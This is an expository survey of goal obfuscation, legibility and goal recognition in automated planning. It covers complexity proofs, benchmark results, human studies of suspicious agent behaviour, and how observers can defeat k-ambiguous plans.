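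Kulkarni and colleagues show that their problem belongs to EXPSPACE by limiting the length of a plan. A plan never needs to repeat a combination of state and belief, so its length can be limited to the number of such combinations. A program can guess the plan one action at a time and store only the current state, the current belief and the number of steps so far. The belief takes one bit for each of the 2^f states, and the step counter needs about as many. Savitch proved in 1970 that a program that guesses can be replaced by one that does not, using at most the square of the memory, which is still exponential here. This half of the proof covers every k and j.

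The other half starts from planning without observations, which Haslum and Jonsson (1999) proved EXPSPACE-complete in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*. The planner knows only that the initial state is one of several, learns nothing while the plan runs, and needs a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from all of them. Rintanen's own proof shows why this problem needs so much memory. He builds a planning problem that imitates a computer with an exponentially long memory tape, although the problem can describe only one cell of the tape. The unknown initial state determines which cell that is, so a plan that works for every possible initial state must handle every cell correctly.

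Kulkarni and colleagues turn any such problem into one of theirs. If the original goal is φ, the candidate goals are φ and not-φ, and the true goal is φ. Suppose the observer's final belief leaves only one candidate goal possible. Because the actor has reached φ, φ must hold in every state of that belief, so the same actions solve the original problem. Conversely, a solution to the original problem makes φ hold in every state of the final belief, so not-φ is impossible.

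The construction needs two repairs. First, it gives the observer no observations, so under the update rule the observer must consider every possible action at every step, whereas the planner in the original problem knows its own actions. A sensor that reports only which action the actor took removes this mismatch. Second, the hardness result depends on actions whose effects vary with the state, but the actions that Kulkarni and colleagues define have fixed effects. Haslum and Jonsson show that planning without observations is only PSPACE-complete when actions are deterministic and have fixed effects. Splitting each varying action into fixed-effect actions, one for each circumstance, solves this problem if they all produce the same symbol, because the observer then cannot tell which of them the actor used.

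With these repairs, the proof settles 1-legibility, and adding j − 1 candidate goals that always hold extends it to j-legibility for any j below n. It does not settle ambiguity, because Kulkarni and colleagues state it for k = j = 1. Every plan that reaches the true goal is 1-ambiguous, so the case k = 1 is just the classical planning problem of deciding whether a plan exists.

The theorem is too strong for k of two or more, because the planner does not need to know the whole belief to ensure ambiguity. A program can guess the actor's plan and k − 1 matching decoy plans in parallel, one step at a time, and store only the k current states, which takes k × f bits. Deciding whether a k-ambiguous plan exists is therefore in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-complete because it includes classical planning as the special case in which every decoy goal always holds. The same method does not work for legibility,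 because ruling out a goal depends on every state in the belief.

The argument also suggests a different way to compute ambiguous plans, using a standard classical planner that never has to store a belief. The planner would search a world made of k copies of the original, one for the actor and one for each decoy, in which all copies must produce the same symbol at each step.

These results describe the worst case, and many problems are much easier. For example, a 10-by-10 grid has 100 cells, so there are 2^100 possible sets of cells. But with the vertical-or-horizontal sensor and a known starting cell, the observer's belief depends only on how many moves of each kind the actor has made, and at most 100 different beliefs can arise.

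### The 2019 experiments

Kulkarni and colleagues tested their planner in 2019 on three standard planning domains. Blocksworld is the block-stacking domain of the earlier example. In Logistics, trucks and aircraft deliver packages, and in Driverlog, drivers walk to trucks and drive them. The researchers generated 50 random problems in each domain, with five candidate goals per problem. The observer saw the type of each action, such as "load truck", but not the objects involved. Ambiguous plans had to leave at least three goals open (k = 3). For legible plans, the researchers used three candidate goals and allowed two to remain open (j = 2), so a plan passed if it ruled out one goal.

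The planner had 20 minutes per problem. Counting ambiguity and legibility together, it reached the limit on 8 of the 50 problems in Blocksworld, 11 in Logistics and 6 in Driverlog. The table gives average running times and plan lengths for the remaining problems, alongside those of the shortest plan for the true goal.

| Domain | Ambiguous plan | Legible plan | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 197 s, 12.3 steps | 214 s, 12.4 steps | 1.0 s, 9.6 steps |
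| Logistics | 206 s, 28.6 steps | 248 s, 27.3 steps | 8.3 s, 23.7 steps |
| Driverlog | 145 s, 14.3 steps | 186 s, 13.5 steps | 1.5 s, 11.2 steps |

Hiding the goal made plans 21% to 28% longer, and showing it made them 15% to 29% longer. These increases may be larger than hiding or showing a goal requires, because the planner does not look for the shortest ambiguous or legible plan.

The actor takes a modest number of extra steps, but the planner needs much more time. In Blocksworld it took about 200 times as long as finding the shortest plan, and in Logistics 25 to 30 times as long. The averages leave out the 25 problems that reached the limit, so the typical time across all 150 was higher. Legible plans took 9% to 28% longer to find than ambiguous ones in every domain, even though the ambiguity times include the extra work of the randomised version and the legibility requirement was lenient.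 We would expect this if ruling goals out is harder than keeping them possible, but the heuristic may explain part of the difference.

The planner solved most problems at Δ = 1, where it tells nodes apart by the actor's state alone, so the search rarely discarded the only good route as a duplicate, as it does in the port example. Each node can still take a lot of computation at a small Δ, because it carries a full belief, and to update that belief the planner tries every action in every state in it. Kulkarni and colleagues used problems with four to eight blocks, the largest of which had 89 facts and 144 actions. Beliefs can grow quickly even in this range, since four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways and eight blocks in 394,353. The planner was built on Pyperplan, which is written in Python, and a faster implementation would probably lower the times.

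An earlier experiment in the 2018 version gave a similar result for legibility, with different domains and stricter settings. Kulkarni and colleagues required five possible goals for ambiguity and at most three for legibility, and ran the search only at the smallest belief size. Ambiguous plans took an average of 32 seconds in Blocksworld, 38 in Storage, a warehouse domain, and 56 in Gripper, where a robot carries objects between rooms. Legible plans took 204, 14 and 383 seconds, respectively. The planner found no legible plan for 3 of the 15 Blocksworld problems and 1 of the 10 Gripper problems, though a search with a larger Δ might have found one. Times varied widely, and in Blocksworld the standard deviation for ambiguous plans was 82 seconds, more than twice the average, so a few hard problems probably account for much of the total.

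### Methods published since

Later researchers have mostly changed the problem instead of speeding up this search. Kulkarni and colleagues themselves used integer programming for two observers. Others have gone back to assuming that observers see the actor's position, so the planner does not need to track a large belief.

Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, model the problem as choosing paths on a graph where the observer sees the actor at some or all of the nodes. The actor prepares a set of paths, with at least one to every destination. The upper disclosing distance of the set is the farthest the actor can still be from its destination when the observer can first be sure where it is going. The algorithms find either the lowest-cost set of paths that keeps this distance below a limit, or the set with the smallest distance for a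 given budget. The solutions are exact, whereas the 2019 search does not try to minimise cost.

They prove that each path in a good set needs cover from only one or two others, so the algorithms can build the set from shortest paths without considering every combination of routes. On the grid with a fully informed observer, two paths are enough for A and B. Both go north to (0,6), then one turns west and the other east. That turn reveals the actor's destination with two moves left, and both paths are as short as possible.

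If C at (0,−9) is added, the same protection requires some path to A or B to go south to (0,−6) first, so that the observer remains unsure until the actor is two moves from C. The shortest such path takes 21 moves instead of nine. An isolated goal can be hidden only if paths to other goals sometimes pass close to it. The 2019 planner would have dropped C from the set, giving a smaller k.

The method of Bernardini and colleagues needs a graph with one node for every state. This suits road networks, but in a planning problem the number of states can double with every added fact.

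Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, handle general planning problems without using beliefs. Their actor goes to an intermediate state before heading for its real goal. The intermediate state may be a landmark of a decoy goal or a state that is central to several goals. On the grid, the state with the smallest maximum distance to A and B is (0,6), and passing through it gives the familiar route straight north. Price and colleagues do not count this as deception, because every move on it belongs to a shortest route to B. They prefer to exclude the real goal when choosing the central state, which on this grid sends the actor to A first. That route takes 15 moves, and only its three moves west are deceptive by their definition.

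They compared twelve variants against two goal recognisers on several planning domains. The most deceptive variants produced plans whose costs were too high for practical use, while others deceived less but had lower plan costs. The method has no equivalent of k-ambiguity, because its success depends on how the observer infers goals.

A learned policy moves most of the computation to training. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained policies that work on new and larger maps without further training, adapt to changes in real time and let the user set the level of deception. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), Yu and colleagues instead have a conventional path planner propose several routes and a visual language model pick the most private one using an overhead view of the space. Both approaches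 concern movement through physical space, and unlike a k-ambiguous plan, neither guarantees a minimum level of remaining uncertainty for the observer.

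## Keeping goals equally likely at every step

If the observer's sensor doesn't blur the moves it sees, an actor can only delay the observer from working out the actor's goal. Obfuscation then depends on how probable the observer thinks each goal is after each move.

### From distances to probabilities

The cost difference that ranks goals on a map can also give each goal a probability. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, use this formula for an actor that started at s and has reached n:

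P(g) = α × e^−(cost(n, g) − cost(s, g))

Each cost is that of the lowest-cost route, and the constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that the goals are equally probable at the start. An observer with a reason to favour one of them multiplies each goal's term by its prior probability.

On the grid, moving east brings the actor one step closer to B and one step farther from A, which multiplies the odds in favour of B by e², or about 7.4. Moving north brings the actor one step closer to both goals and leaves the odds unchanged. The table shows the probability of B on two of the shortest routes.

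| Moves made | All north moves first | All east moves first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Both routes cost nine and contain three moves east that raise the probability of B by the same amounts. The actor can only choose when to make those moves.

With C at (0,−9) as a third candidate, the actor cannot keep all three goals equally likely for even one move, because the start is the only cell where their cost differences are equal. After one move north, C's probability falls from one third to 6%, while A's and B's rise to 47% each. Against a fully informed observer, the actor therefore has to choose one decoy.

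The formula uses the actor's start and present position and ignores the route between them. Ramirez and Geffner's 2010 method compared the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that does not, which requires solving two planning problems per goal for each new observation. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, proved that on a map the present position is almost always enough to rank the goals in the same order. The cost of the moves already made is the same for every goal, so it cancels out of the comparison.

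Ramirez and Geffner also used a different curve to turn costs into probabilities. They gave each goal a weight of 1/(1 + e^X), where X is how much costlier the cheapest plan becomes when it must include the observed actions. On the grid, this puts B at 0.81 after one move east. If the actor steps back and then east again, B rises to 0.87, and further dithering pushes it towards 0.88. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, identified the flaw that the observer becomes more confident as the behaviour makes less sense. The plain exponential stays at 0.88 however long the actor dithers. They wanted confidence to fall, so they proposed a formula that keeps the goals in the same order but makes their probabilities more equal as the actor wastes more moves. Low confidence could then warn the observer that the actor may be trying to deceive.

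There is a limit to how close to its goal an actor can get before the observer favours that goal. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, call it the radius of maximum probability. It is the distance within which a goal g is certain to be the most probable:

radius(g) = the smallest value, over all other goals g′, of (cost(g, g′) + cost(s, g) − cost(s, g′)) ÷ 2

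For B, with A as the other goal, the radius is (6 + 9 − 9) ÷ 2 = 3. However long its route, the actor cannot keep A as likely as B once it is fewer than three moves from B. The route that goes north first reaches this limit, with its last tie at (0,6), exactly three moves from B. A decoy closer to B allows a later tie. With (1,6) as the decoy, the radius is two, but a pursuer can then cover both goals from one spot. Masters and Sardina point out that airport guards could use the radius to watch only the area around the gate they want to protect, without following a suspect all over the terminal.

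### Privacy-preserving plans

A planner doesn't need to calculate probabilities to find routes like the one that goes north first. Keren and colleagues preserve privacy with plans that share the longest possible run of observations with a plan for another goal. They give an ordinary planner a problem with two imaginary actors, one for each goal, whose actions count slightly less toward the plan's total while both produce the same observations. The joint plan with the lowest total then keeps the two indistinguishable for as long as possible.

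*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) had already used a simpler version for an observer who sees everything. Each actor's separate move costs 1, and a move the two actors share costs 2 − ε for the pair. To keep the discount from justifying a detour, ε must be less than 1 divided by the cost of reaching the second most expensive goal. On the grid that limit is 1/9, so ε could be 0.1. The plans for A and B then cost 18 in total if the actors separate immediately, and 17.4, the minimum, if they first share six moves north.

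An actor whose true goal is B repeats this calculation for every other candidate and keeps the longest shared run. The shared run with C has length zero, because the only shortest route to C goes straight south. An actor heading for C therefore reveals its goal with its first move, unless it takes a longer route.

The longest run for any pair of goals is the setting's worst case distinctiveness. The name reflects the observer's point of view, since this is the best case for the actor. When the sensor is noisy, the actor may be exposed much sooner than the number suggests, because Keren and colleagues count a path as hidden if at least one of the observation sequences it might produce also fits another goal, however unlikely that sequence is. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* measures the longest hidden stretch by its cost, which gives a different answer when moves have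 different costs.

In their 2016 experiments, Keren and colleagues measured how much a weak sensor and the choice of route each help an actor hide its goal. They used 20 Logistics problems, 12 Blocksworld problems and 34 grid maps. When the observer saw every action, an actor taking optimal plans could hide its goal for an average of only one action in Logistics, 5.3 in Blocksworld and 2.8 on the maps. When some actions were hidden and the observer saw only the type of the others, the averages rose to 13 in Logistics and 8.5 in Blocksworld. On the maps, hiding a tenth of the moves and merging cells into groups of four raised the average only to 3.1. Keren and colleagues also proved that a finer sensor can never increase worst case distinctiveness, the longest an actor can hide its goal. Switching off a phone's GPS therefore cannot shorten the time an actor can hide, though the actor then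 has to navigate with less accurate information.

### Redesigning the environment

In goal recognition design, the observer uses the same measure to decide how to change the environment. Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced the problem in 2014 with the example of an airport hall that has one entrance and two boarding gates. A passenger can walk four steps towards both gates before turning. One well-placed barrier reduces the four steps to zero without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. Keren and colleagues require this last condition for travellers' comfort. Among the designs that satisfy it and achieve the greatest reduction, they choose the one that removes the fewest actions.

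One barrier is also enough in our grid. If the observer blocks the move north from (0,0), an actor taking a shortest route must first move east or west, which reveals its goal. Each goal still has 28 shortest routes of nine moves.

The barrier works only if actors insist on shortest routes. Suppose an actor bound for B goes one cell west, six north and four east, which takes eleven moves and avoids the blocked one. The observer gives B a probability of 0.12 for the first seven moves and 0.5 after the eighth, and favours B only after the ninth. By making two extra moves, the actor hides its goal for longer than any shortest route allowed before the observer built the barrier.

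Ang, Chan and colleagues make this objection in general terms in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (2017). If being recognised is bad for the actor, it will plan with recognition in mind, and a measure that assumes shortest routes no longer predicts its behaviour. They model this as a game in which, at every move, an attacker takes a step and a defender chooses one target to guard. The attacker loses d per move, and a further q whenever the defender is guarding the attacker's target. It gains a fixed value when it reaches that target.

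Suppose the defender on the grid always guards the goal that the cost formula favours, and tosses a coin when the goals are tied. With the barrier in place, an attacker on a shortest route to B makes nine moves, and the defender guards B for 8.5 of them on average. On the eleven-move route, the defender guards B for only three. The detour is better for the attacker whenever 5.5q is more than 2d, so even a modest penalty for each move on which B is guarded justifies it.

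A defender who expected such detours would not simply guard the favourite, and the attacker would have to adjust. Ang and colleagues therefore use linear programming to compute randomised strategies for both sides together. To keep the calculation manageable, they let the defender's choice depend only on the attacker's current position, and the attacker's choice only on its position and target. They left open whether this restriction makes the solution worse. In a second version of the game, the defender first blocks a limited number of moves, anticipating the attacker's response.

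Another way to redesign the setting is to give the actor information. Keren, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents*, describe an actor that has to reach one of two goals on a map with hidden dangers. Without this help, the actor may go up whichever goal it has, and the worst case distinctiveness is four. If the observer truthfully tells it that a certain cell on the right is safe, an actor with the second goal prefers to go right, and the first move reveals the goal. If the observer also tells it that a cell on the left is safe, both kinds of actor may go up again, and the worst case distinctiveness returns to four. The observer has to choose carefully what to reveal, because extra information can undo the benefit. The method also assumes that the actor does not know why the observer is being helpful.

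### Transparent planning

An actor with a cooperative observer can use the same probabilities to show its goal as early as possible. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) treat the goal as conveyed when the observer's probability for it exceeds that of every other goal by at least 1/n, where n is the number of candidates. The grid has two candidates, A and B, so the margin is 0.5 and B needs a probability of at least 0.75. One move east gives B a probability of 0.88, while the actor that goes north first does not meet the condition until its seventh move.

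Unlike a j-legible plan, a transparent plan does not have to reach the goal. On the grid it can be a single move east, after which the actor can finish any way it likes. The actor may even move away from its goal if this communicates more. In one example, a robot must spell BASH with lettered blocks, and the observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The best first step for either word is to put the H on the table, so that move doesn't help the observer tell which word the robot is spelling. The robot instead starts with the S, which an efficient plan would move first only for BASH, and then builds ASH. If the observer still needs convincing, the robot can take the A off and put it back again. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which an adult repeatedly bumped into a closed cupboard until a toddler understood that the adult wanted to put something inside.

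They tested their planner on nine domains against an ordinary planner called LAMA, counting the actions each needed to convey the goal to a simulated observer. For observers that infer goals from costs, the transparent planner needed between 37% and 85% as many actions as LAMA. When the observer instead counted how many of each goal's landmarks the actor had completed, the two planners were about equal in five domains, and the transparent planner needed 34% to 92% more actions in the other four. It chose actions that would convey the goal to a cost-based observer, and those actions often postponed the landmarks that the other observer was counting. An actor that keeps its possible goals equally likely for one kind of observer may likewise reveal its true goal to another.

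MacNally and colleagues remark that hiding a goal should only require leading the observer to a different belief, such as one that gives the goals equal probabilities. They found it hard to think of cases where this would be worth doing if the observer is entirely passive. The convoy and guarded-target examples avoid this difficulty because their observers respond to what they infer.

### How people react to ambiguity

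MacNally and colleagues used only simulated observers and left tests with people to future work. Masters and colleagues have since shown people videos of agents that behave ambiguously and asked them to report anything suspicious. They define three kinds of behaviour in relation to "risky" goals, which are those the observer considers dangerous:

- In obfuscation, the actor keeps a risky goal about as probable as some other goal.
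- In loitering, the actor moves about without direction near a risky goal, roughly at its radius of maximum probability.
- In deception, the actor keeps some other goal at least as probable as the real one.

They use the exponential formula for the probabilities, but do not specify how close two probabilities must be to count as about equal. An obfuscating plan is optimal if no other plan to the same goal contains more obfuscating actions. This definition needs a limit on plan length, since otherwise an actor on the grid could keep adding obfuscating actions by pacing up and down the starting column. With a limit of nine moves, the optimal plan is to go six north and then three east.

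One algorithm for deception is named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace. The actor covers half the distance to its goal, turns aside to a randomly chosen place, and repeats this until it is within the radius. The actor then goes straight to the goal.

Masters and colleagues recruited 30 people online and collected 430 valid judgements. Each person watched up to 15 videos from three domains. In a warehouse, robots might be pushing boxes into storage or out of the door. In a hospital, robots might be going to recharge or to sabotage an MRI scanner. In a delivery network, three chemicals were dangerous only if they all reached the same place. The researchers told participants that the agents knew someone might be watching. Participants could press "Safe" to end the video or "Suspicious" to alert security, after which they could press "Stop".

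The videos showed the three behaviours and two baselines, in which the agent followed an optimal plan to a safe or a dangerous goal. The table's step counts are averages over the trials in which participants pressed the relevant buttons.

| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Stopped | Judged safe | Steps before the alarm | Steps from alarm to stop | Distance from danger at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
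| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13% | 53% | 13.6 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 6% | 16.2 | 2.5 | 14.7 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 74% | 9% | 23.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 9% | 22.3 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Deception | 88% | 79% | 12% | 30.2 | 4.4 | 11.6 |

Participants flagged the obfuscating agent about eight steps later than an agent that took the direct route to a dangerous goal, and it got about three steps closer to the goal before they did. The distances varied widely between trials, but obfuscating and deceptive agents together got significantly closer than the others before being flagged. This suggests that routes that are ambiguous according to the formula are also harder for people to interpret.

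However, the ambiguity did not keep people from acting. They flagged 85% of the obfuscating agents and stopped 74%. Participants could raise an alarm without having worked out the goal. Someone who thinks a robot is equally likely to be recharging or sabotaging a scanner has good reason to alert security, because a false alarm does little harm. Keeping two goals at a probability of 0.5 each protects an actor from an observer who waits until it is sure, but not from one who weighs the harm each goal could do. The study did not ask participants which goal they thought the agent had, so the alarms are only indirect evidence of their ability to infer goals.

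Masters and colleagues' three behaviours drew significantly more alarms than the safe baseline, but fewer than the agent that went straight to a dangerous goal. Obfuscation drew the fewest alarms of the four behaviours that approached danger. The alarm counts therefore only partly support the paper's conclusion that the three behaviours were significantly more suspicious than the baselines.

The design cannot show whether ambiguity alone arouses suspicion, because every ambiguous agent was also heading for a dangerous goal. Testing this would require agents that take ambiguous routes to safe goals. The closest evidence comes from the safe baseline in the delivery network, where participants in preliminary tests had found the agents' actions hard to interpret. The researchers improved the instructions and slowed the animations, but the odds that participants would flag a harmless delivery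 were still 46 times as high as for a harmless robot in the hospital, and six times as high as in the warehouse. People may be suspicious of behaviour they do not understand, although this domain also differed from the others in its goals and number of available actions.

People may also be more or less confident about an actor's goal than the exponential formula predicts. Another rule makes each goal's probability proportional to the cost ratio that Persiani and Hellström use. Masters and Sardina report that this rule matched human judgements best among three candidates in an earlier study. On the grid, both rules give A and B equal probability while the actor goes north. Over the last three moves, the ratio rule gives B probabilities of only 0.55, 0.59 and 0.63, while the exponential formula gives 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. If people judge more like the ratio rule, a human teammate would learn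 much less from one move east than transparent planning assumes.

Loitering produced the largest disagreement between the formula and the participants. A loiterer goes straight to the edge of the radius and then wanders, so the formula favours the dangerous goal. On the grid, it would give B a probability of 0.998 for a loiterer at (3,3). Yet participants took 8.2 steps after raising the alarm to stop a loiterer, about three times as many as for an agent heading straight for danger. They may have doubted that an aimless agent had any goal, which would fit Masters and Sardina's proposal that confidence should fall as behaviour becomes more wasteful. They may also have seen no urgency, since the agent was not getting closer. Masters and colleagues suggest that a deceiver could exploit this by sending one agent to loiter and hold the observer's attention while a second goes to the real goal.

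## Plans that stay ambiguous when the observer knows the algorithm

A plan is k-ambiguous if, for each of k goals, some plan would have produced the same observations. Those plans count even if the actor would never use them. An observer who has the actor's planning program can run it once for each candidate goal and compare the results with the observations. This replay attack can identify the true goal even when the plan is k-ambiguous.

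### The replay attack

In the grid with A and B as the only candidates, the sensor reports each move as vertical (V) or horizontal (H). The ambiguity heuristic rates a move north and a sideways move towards the goal as equally good, so the planner needs a tie-breaking rule. Suppose it prefers east, then north, then west, then south. For B, it goes three cells east and then six north, and the observer receives HHHVVVVVV. For A, a move east leads away from the goal, so the planner goes six cells north and then three west, and the observer receives VVVVVVHHH.

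Both plans are 2-ambiguous. HHHVVVVVV fits both the journey to B and a journey to A that goes three cells west and then six north. However, this planner never takes that route to A, so an observer who reruns the planner for both goals gets HHHVVVVVV only for B and knows that the goal is B.

Sreedharan and colleagues say the attack requires an adversary that can run the algorithm and change its inputs. Their framework already assumes that the observer knows the domain, the candidate goals and the sensor model, so the observer only needs to obtain the program. Bernardini and colleagues point out that an observer may not need the program, because it can learn the actor's habits by watching the actor repeatedly.

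The privacy-preserving plans of Keren, Gal and Karpas, in which the actor imitates a plan for another goal (the decoy) for as long as possible, have the same weakness. Chakraborti and colleagues explain that if the observer reruns the method with the decoy as the true goal, the real goal may not become the decoy. Suppose the observer sees every move and the candidate goals are A, B and D = (-3,7), one cell north of A. An actor bound for B does best to go six cells north first. An actor bound for A does best to imitate a journey to D, and can take any shortest route to A, because each is also the start of a shortest route to D. If the planner goes west first for both A and D, the observer can tell from a single move north that the goal is B.

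Bernardini and colleagues found the same effect on a ten-by-ten grid with four destinations. They compared paths the actor chose separately for each destination with an equally costly set it planned jointly. Once the observer had learned the paths, an actor heading for the most isolated destination could hide its goal for four moves with the joint set but for none with the separate set.

### Private plans and secure plans

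Chakraborti and colleagues call an algorithm secure if it produces the same observations whichever hidden goal it is given. They call this property independence of inputs, a phrase they take from Lindell and Štolba. In cryptography, the phrase usually means instead that no participant in a joint computation can base its own input on the others'. If the planner makes random choices, the equivalent requirement is that each observation sequence has the same probability for every hidden goal.

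The effect on the observer follows from Bayes' rule. When the observer receives a sequence o, its odds change as follows:

odds of B against A after o = odds before o × P(o | B) ÷ P(o | A)

For the deterministic planner on the grid, P(HHHVVVVVV | B) is 1 and P(HHHVVVVVV | A) is 0, so the observer becomes certain that the goal is B. For a secure planner the two probabilities are equal, so the observer's odds do not change.

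Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that a secure plan is always private. If k goals share an observation sequence, each goal has a plan that fits the sequence, so the plan is k-ambiguous. A private plan is not always secure, as the replay attack shows.

Security depends on what the planner would have done for the other goals, so one plan isn't enough to judge it. The route three east and six north is secure if the planner would have gone three west and six north to reach A, and insecure if it would have gone north first. Chakraborti and colleagues state this condition correctly in their text but omit it from their formula, which requires only that some plan for every candidate goal fits the observations. HHHVVVVVV meets that requirement whichever route the planner would have taken to A.

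They illustrate the difference with a grid that has three goals, G1, G2 and G3, and a first row that the observer cannot see into. The observations from a red plan leave all three goals possible, and those from a green plan leave only G2 and G3. Both plans are 2-ambiguous and private, but only the red one is secure. If the planner uses the red plan for G1 and G3 but the green one for G2, an observer who sees the green plan knows that the goal is G2. If the planner uses the green plan for both G2 and G3, an observer who sees the red plan knows that the goal is G1. The planner can protect all three goals only by using the red plan for each of them.

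### Hiding the true goal from the planner

In the 2018 version of their paper, Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their obfuscation works only if the observer cannot access the planning process. If the observer can, they suggest adding random noise to the heuristic. That would be enough on this grid if the planner chose at random between equally good moves. Each sequence would then be as likely when the goal is A as when it is B, because the routes to the two goals mirror each other.

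Most problems do not have this symmetry, so a noisy planner's output still gives an observer evidence about the goal, though not certainty. The observer can run the planner many times for each goal and count how often each sequence appears. Suppose a sequence appears in 60% of the runs for one goal and 20% of the runs for another. If the goals were equally likely at first, an observer who sees this sequence can conclude that the first goal is three times as likely as the second.

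In the version published in 2019, Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the noise with a procedure that separates the observations from the true goal:

1. Choose at random a set of k candidate goals that includes the true goal.
2. Pick one goal from this set at random. Kulkarni and colleagues call it the "decoy true goal", although it may happen to be the real one.
3. Run the planner as if the decoy true goal were the actor's goal, with the other k − 1 goals still possible in the observer's final belief.
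4. Keep the observation sequence and discard the plan.
5. Find a plan that reaches the real goal and produces the same sequence, and carry it out.

The last step is always possible, because the real goal is one of the k goals in the final belief. On the grid with k = 2, the set is {A, B} and the random pick is a coin toss.

| True goal | Decoy true goal | What the observer receives | What the actor does |
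|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | HHHVVVVVV | 3 east, 6 north |
| B | A | VVVVVVHHH | 6 north, 3 east |
| A | B | HHHVVVVVV | 3 west, 6 north |
| A | A | VVVVVVHHH | 6 north, 3 west |

Each sequence has a probability of one half whichever goal is true. The observer can rerun the planner to find out which goal the actor gave it, but the actor chose that goal by a coin toss, independently of its true goal.

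The actor can pick a goal from the set by any rule that does not use its knowledge of the true goal, so the coin toss is not essential. For example, it could always give the planner the goal that comes first alphabetically, and the observations would still depend only on the set.

### The cost in computing time

For the last step, Kulkarni and colleagues' planner stores, at every search node, all the plans that fit the observations so far. They also tried a quicker method, which looks for a plan by picking states from the observer's successive beliefs. This sometimes gives an incorrect plan because it does not check that each state can follow from the one before. On the grid, for example, the observer's belief is {(1,0), (-1,0)} after one horizontal move and includes (-1,1) after a further vertical move. The method could pick (1,0) and then (-1,1), although no single move leads from one to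 the other.

The table gives the average times for the 2019 experiments with k = 3. The earlier comparison with legible and shortest plans used the secure version's times for ambiguous plans.

| Domain | Observation sequence only | With the quick method | Secure version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 123 s | 141 s | 197 s |
| Logistics | 159 s | 182 s | 206 s |
| Driverlog | 113 s | 123 s | 145 s |

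The secure version added modestly to the running time of an already slow planner. It took 60% longer than computing the observation sequence alone in Blocksworld, 29% longer in Logistics and 28% longer in Driverlog.

Most of the extra time may be avoidable. Every state in a belief is reached from some state in the previous belief by an action that produces the right symbol, so the planner could start at the real goal in the final belief and work backwards step by step. For HHHVVVVVV and the goal B, it would go back from (3,6) to (3,5) and so on to (3,0), then to (2,0), (1,0) and the start. This would need only the beliefs along the chosen path, which the planner already stores. On the grid these never contain more than 28 cells, whereas 512 walks fit the nine symbols.

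### The 1/k guarantee

Kulkarni and colleagues claim that even a perfectly rational adversary with unlimited computing power has at most a 1/k chance of inferring the true goal. They argue that the adversary can run the planner with each of the k goals until it finds the decoy true goal, but because the actor picked that goal at random from the set, it has only a 1/k chance of being the true goal.

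This argument shows that finding the decoy true goal does not help the adversary, but an adversary can also use other information. We can work out what else the guarantee needs by applying Bayes' rule to the whole procedure. For a goal g in the chosen set K and an observation sequence o:

P(g | K, o) is proportional to P(g) × P(K | g) × P(o | K, g)

P(g) is the prior probability of the goal, P(K | g) is the probability that an actor with that goal chooses the set K, and P(o | K, g) is the probability that it then produces the sequence o. The random pick makes P(o | K, g) the same for every goal in the set. The guarantee holds only if P(g) and P(K | g) are also the same for every goal in the set.

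Suppose the observer's prior gives B a probability of 0.9 and A 0.1. A secure plan reveals nothing, so the observer still gives B a probability of 0.9 afterwards, well above the promised limit of 1/2. With more than k candidates, the observer can even become more confident. Suppose there are five candidates, with a prior of 0.9 for B and 0.025 for each of the others. An observer who learns that the set contains B and two others can exclude the remaining two, which raises B's probability to about 0.95. Security prevents the observer from learning which goal within the set is true, but it does not hide the set or correct an uneven prior.

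Sreedharan and colleagues' book restates the guarantee and adds the condition that the goals are independent, but does not define independence. Perhaps the condition means that no goal should overlap with another. In the port example, suppose the three goals in the set were a red crate on the ship, a red and a blue crate, and a red and a green crate. A plan could keep all three possible, but the observer would still know that a red crate was on board. The condition cannot mean statistical independence, because exactly one candidate goal is the real one, so ruling one out makes the others more likely.

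Because the planner moves on to another set of candidate goals when no plan works for the first, some sets can be more likely for one goal than for another. On the grid with the vertical-or-horizontal sensor, the candidates B = (3,6), P = (5,4) and Q = (1,8) are all nine moves from the start. A plan that could have ended at either B or P needs at least five horizontal and six vertical moves, eleven in total. A plan that covers B and Q also needs at least eleven, but one that covers P and Q needs at least thirteen.

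Suppose k = 2 and the actor is limited to eleven moves. An actor whose goal is P must use the set {B, P}, while an actor whose goal is B uses {B, P} half the time and {B, Q} the other half. If the three goals were equally likely at first, an observer who recovers the set {B, P} concludes that P is twice as likely as B, and can name the goal with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. No other rule for choosing the set would lower this chance. No plan within the limit leaves both P and Q possible, so an observer who always guesses whichever of the two is still possible is right whenever the goal is P or Q, which is two times out of three.

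**Secret random numbers.** The observer may know that the actor chooses the other goals in its set at random, but it must not be able to reproduce the random numbers. Suppose there are five candidate goals, k = 3, and the observer knows that the random numbers select the first two goals on the list other than the true one. An actor with the fourth goal would then choose the first, second and fourth, while an actor with the first or second goal would choose the first three. If the observer knows the set is the first, second and fourth goals, it can tell that the fourth is the true one.

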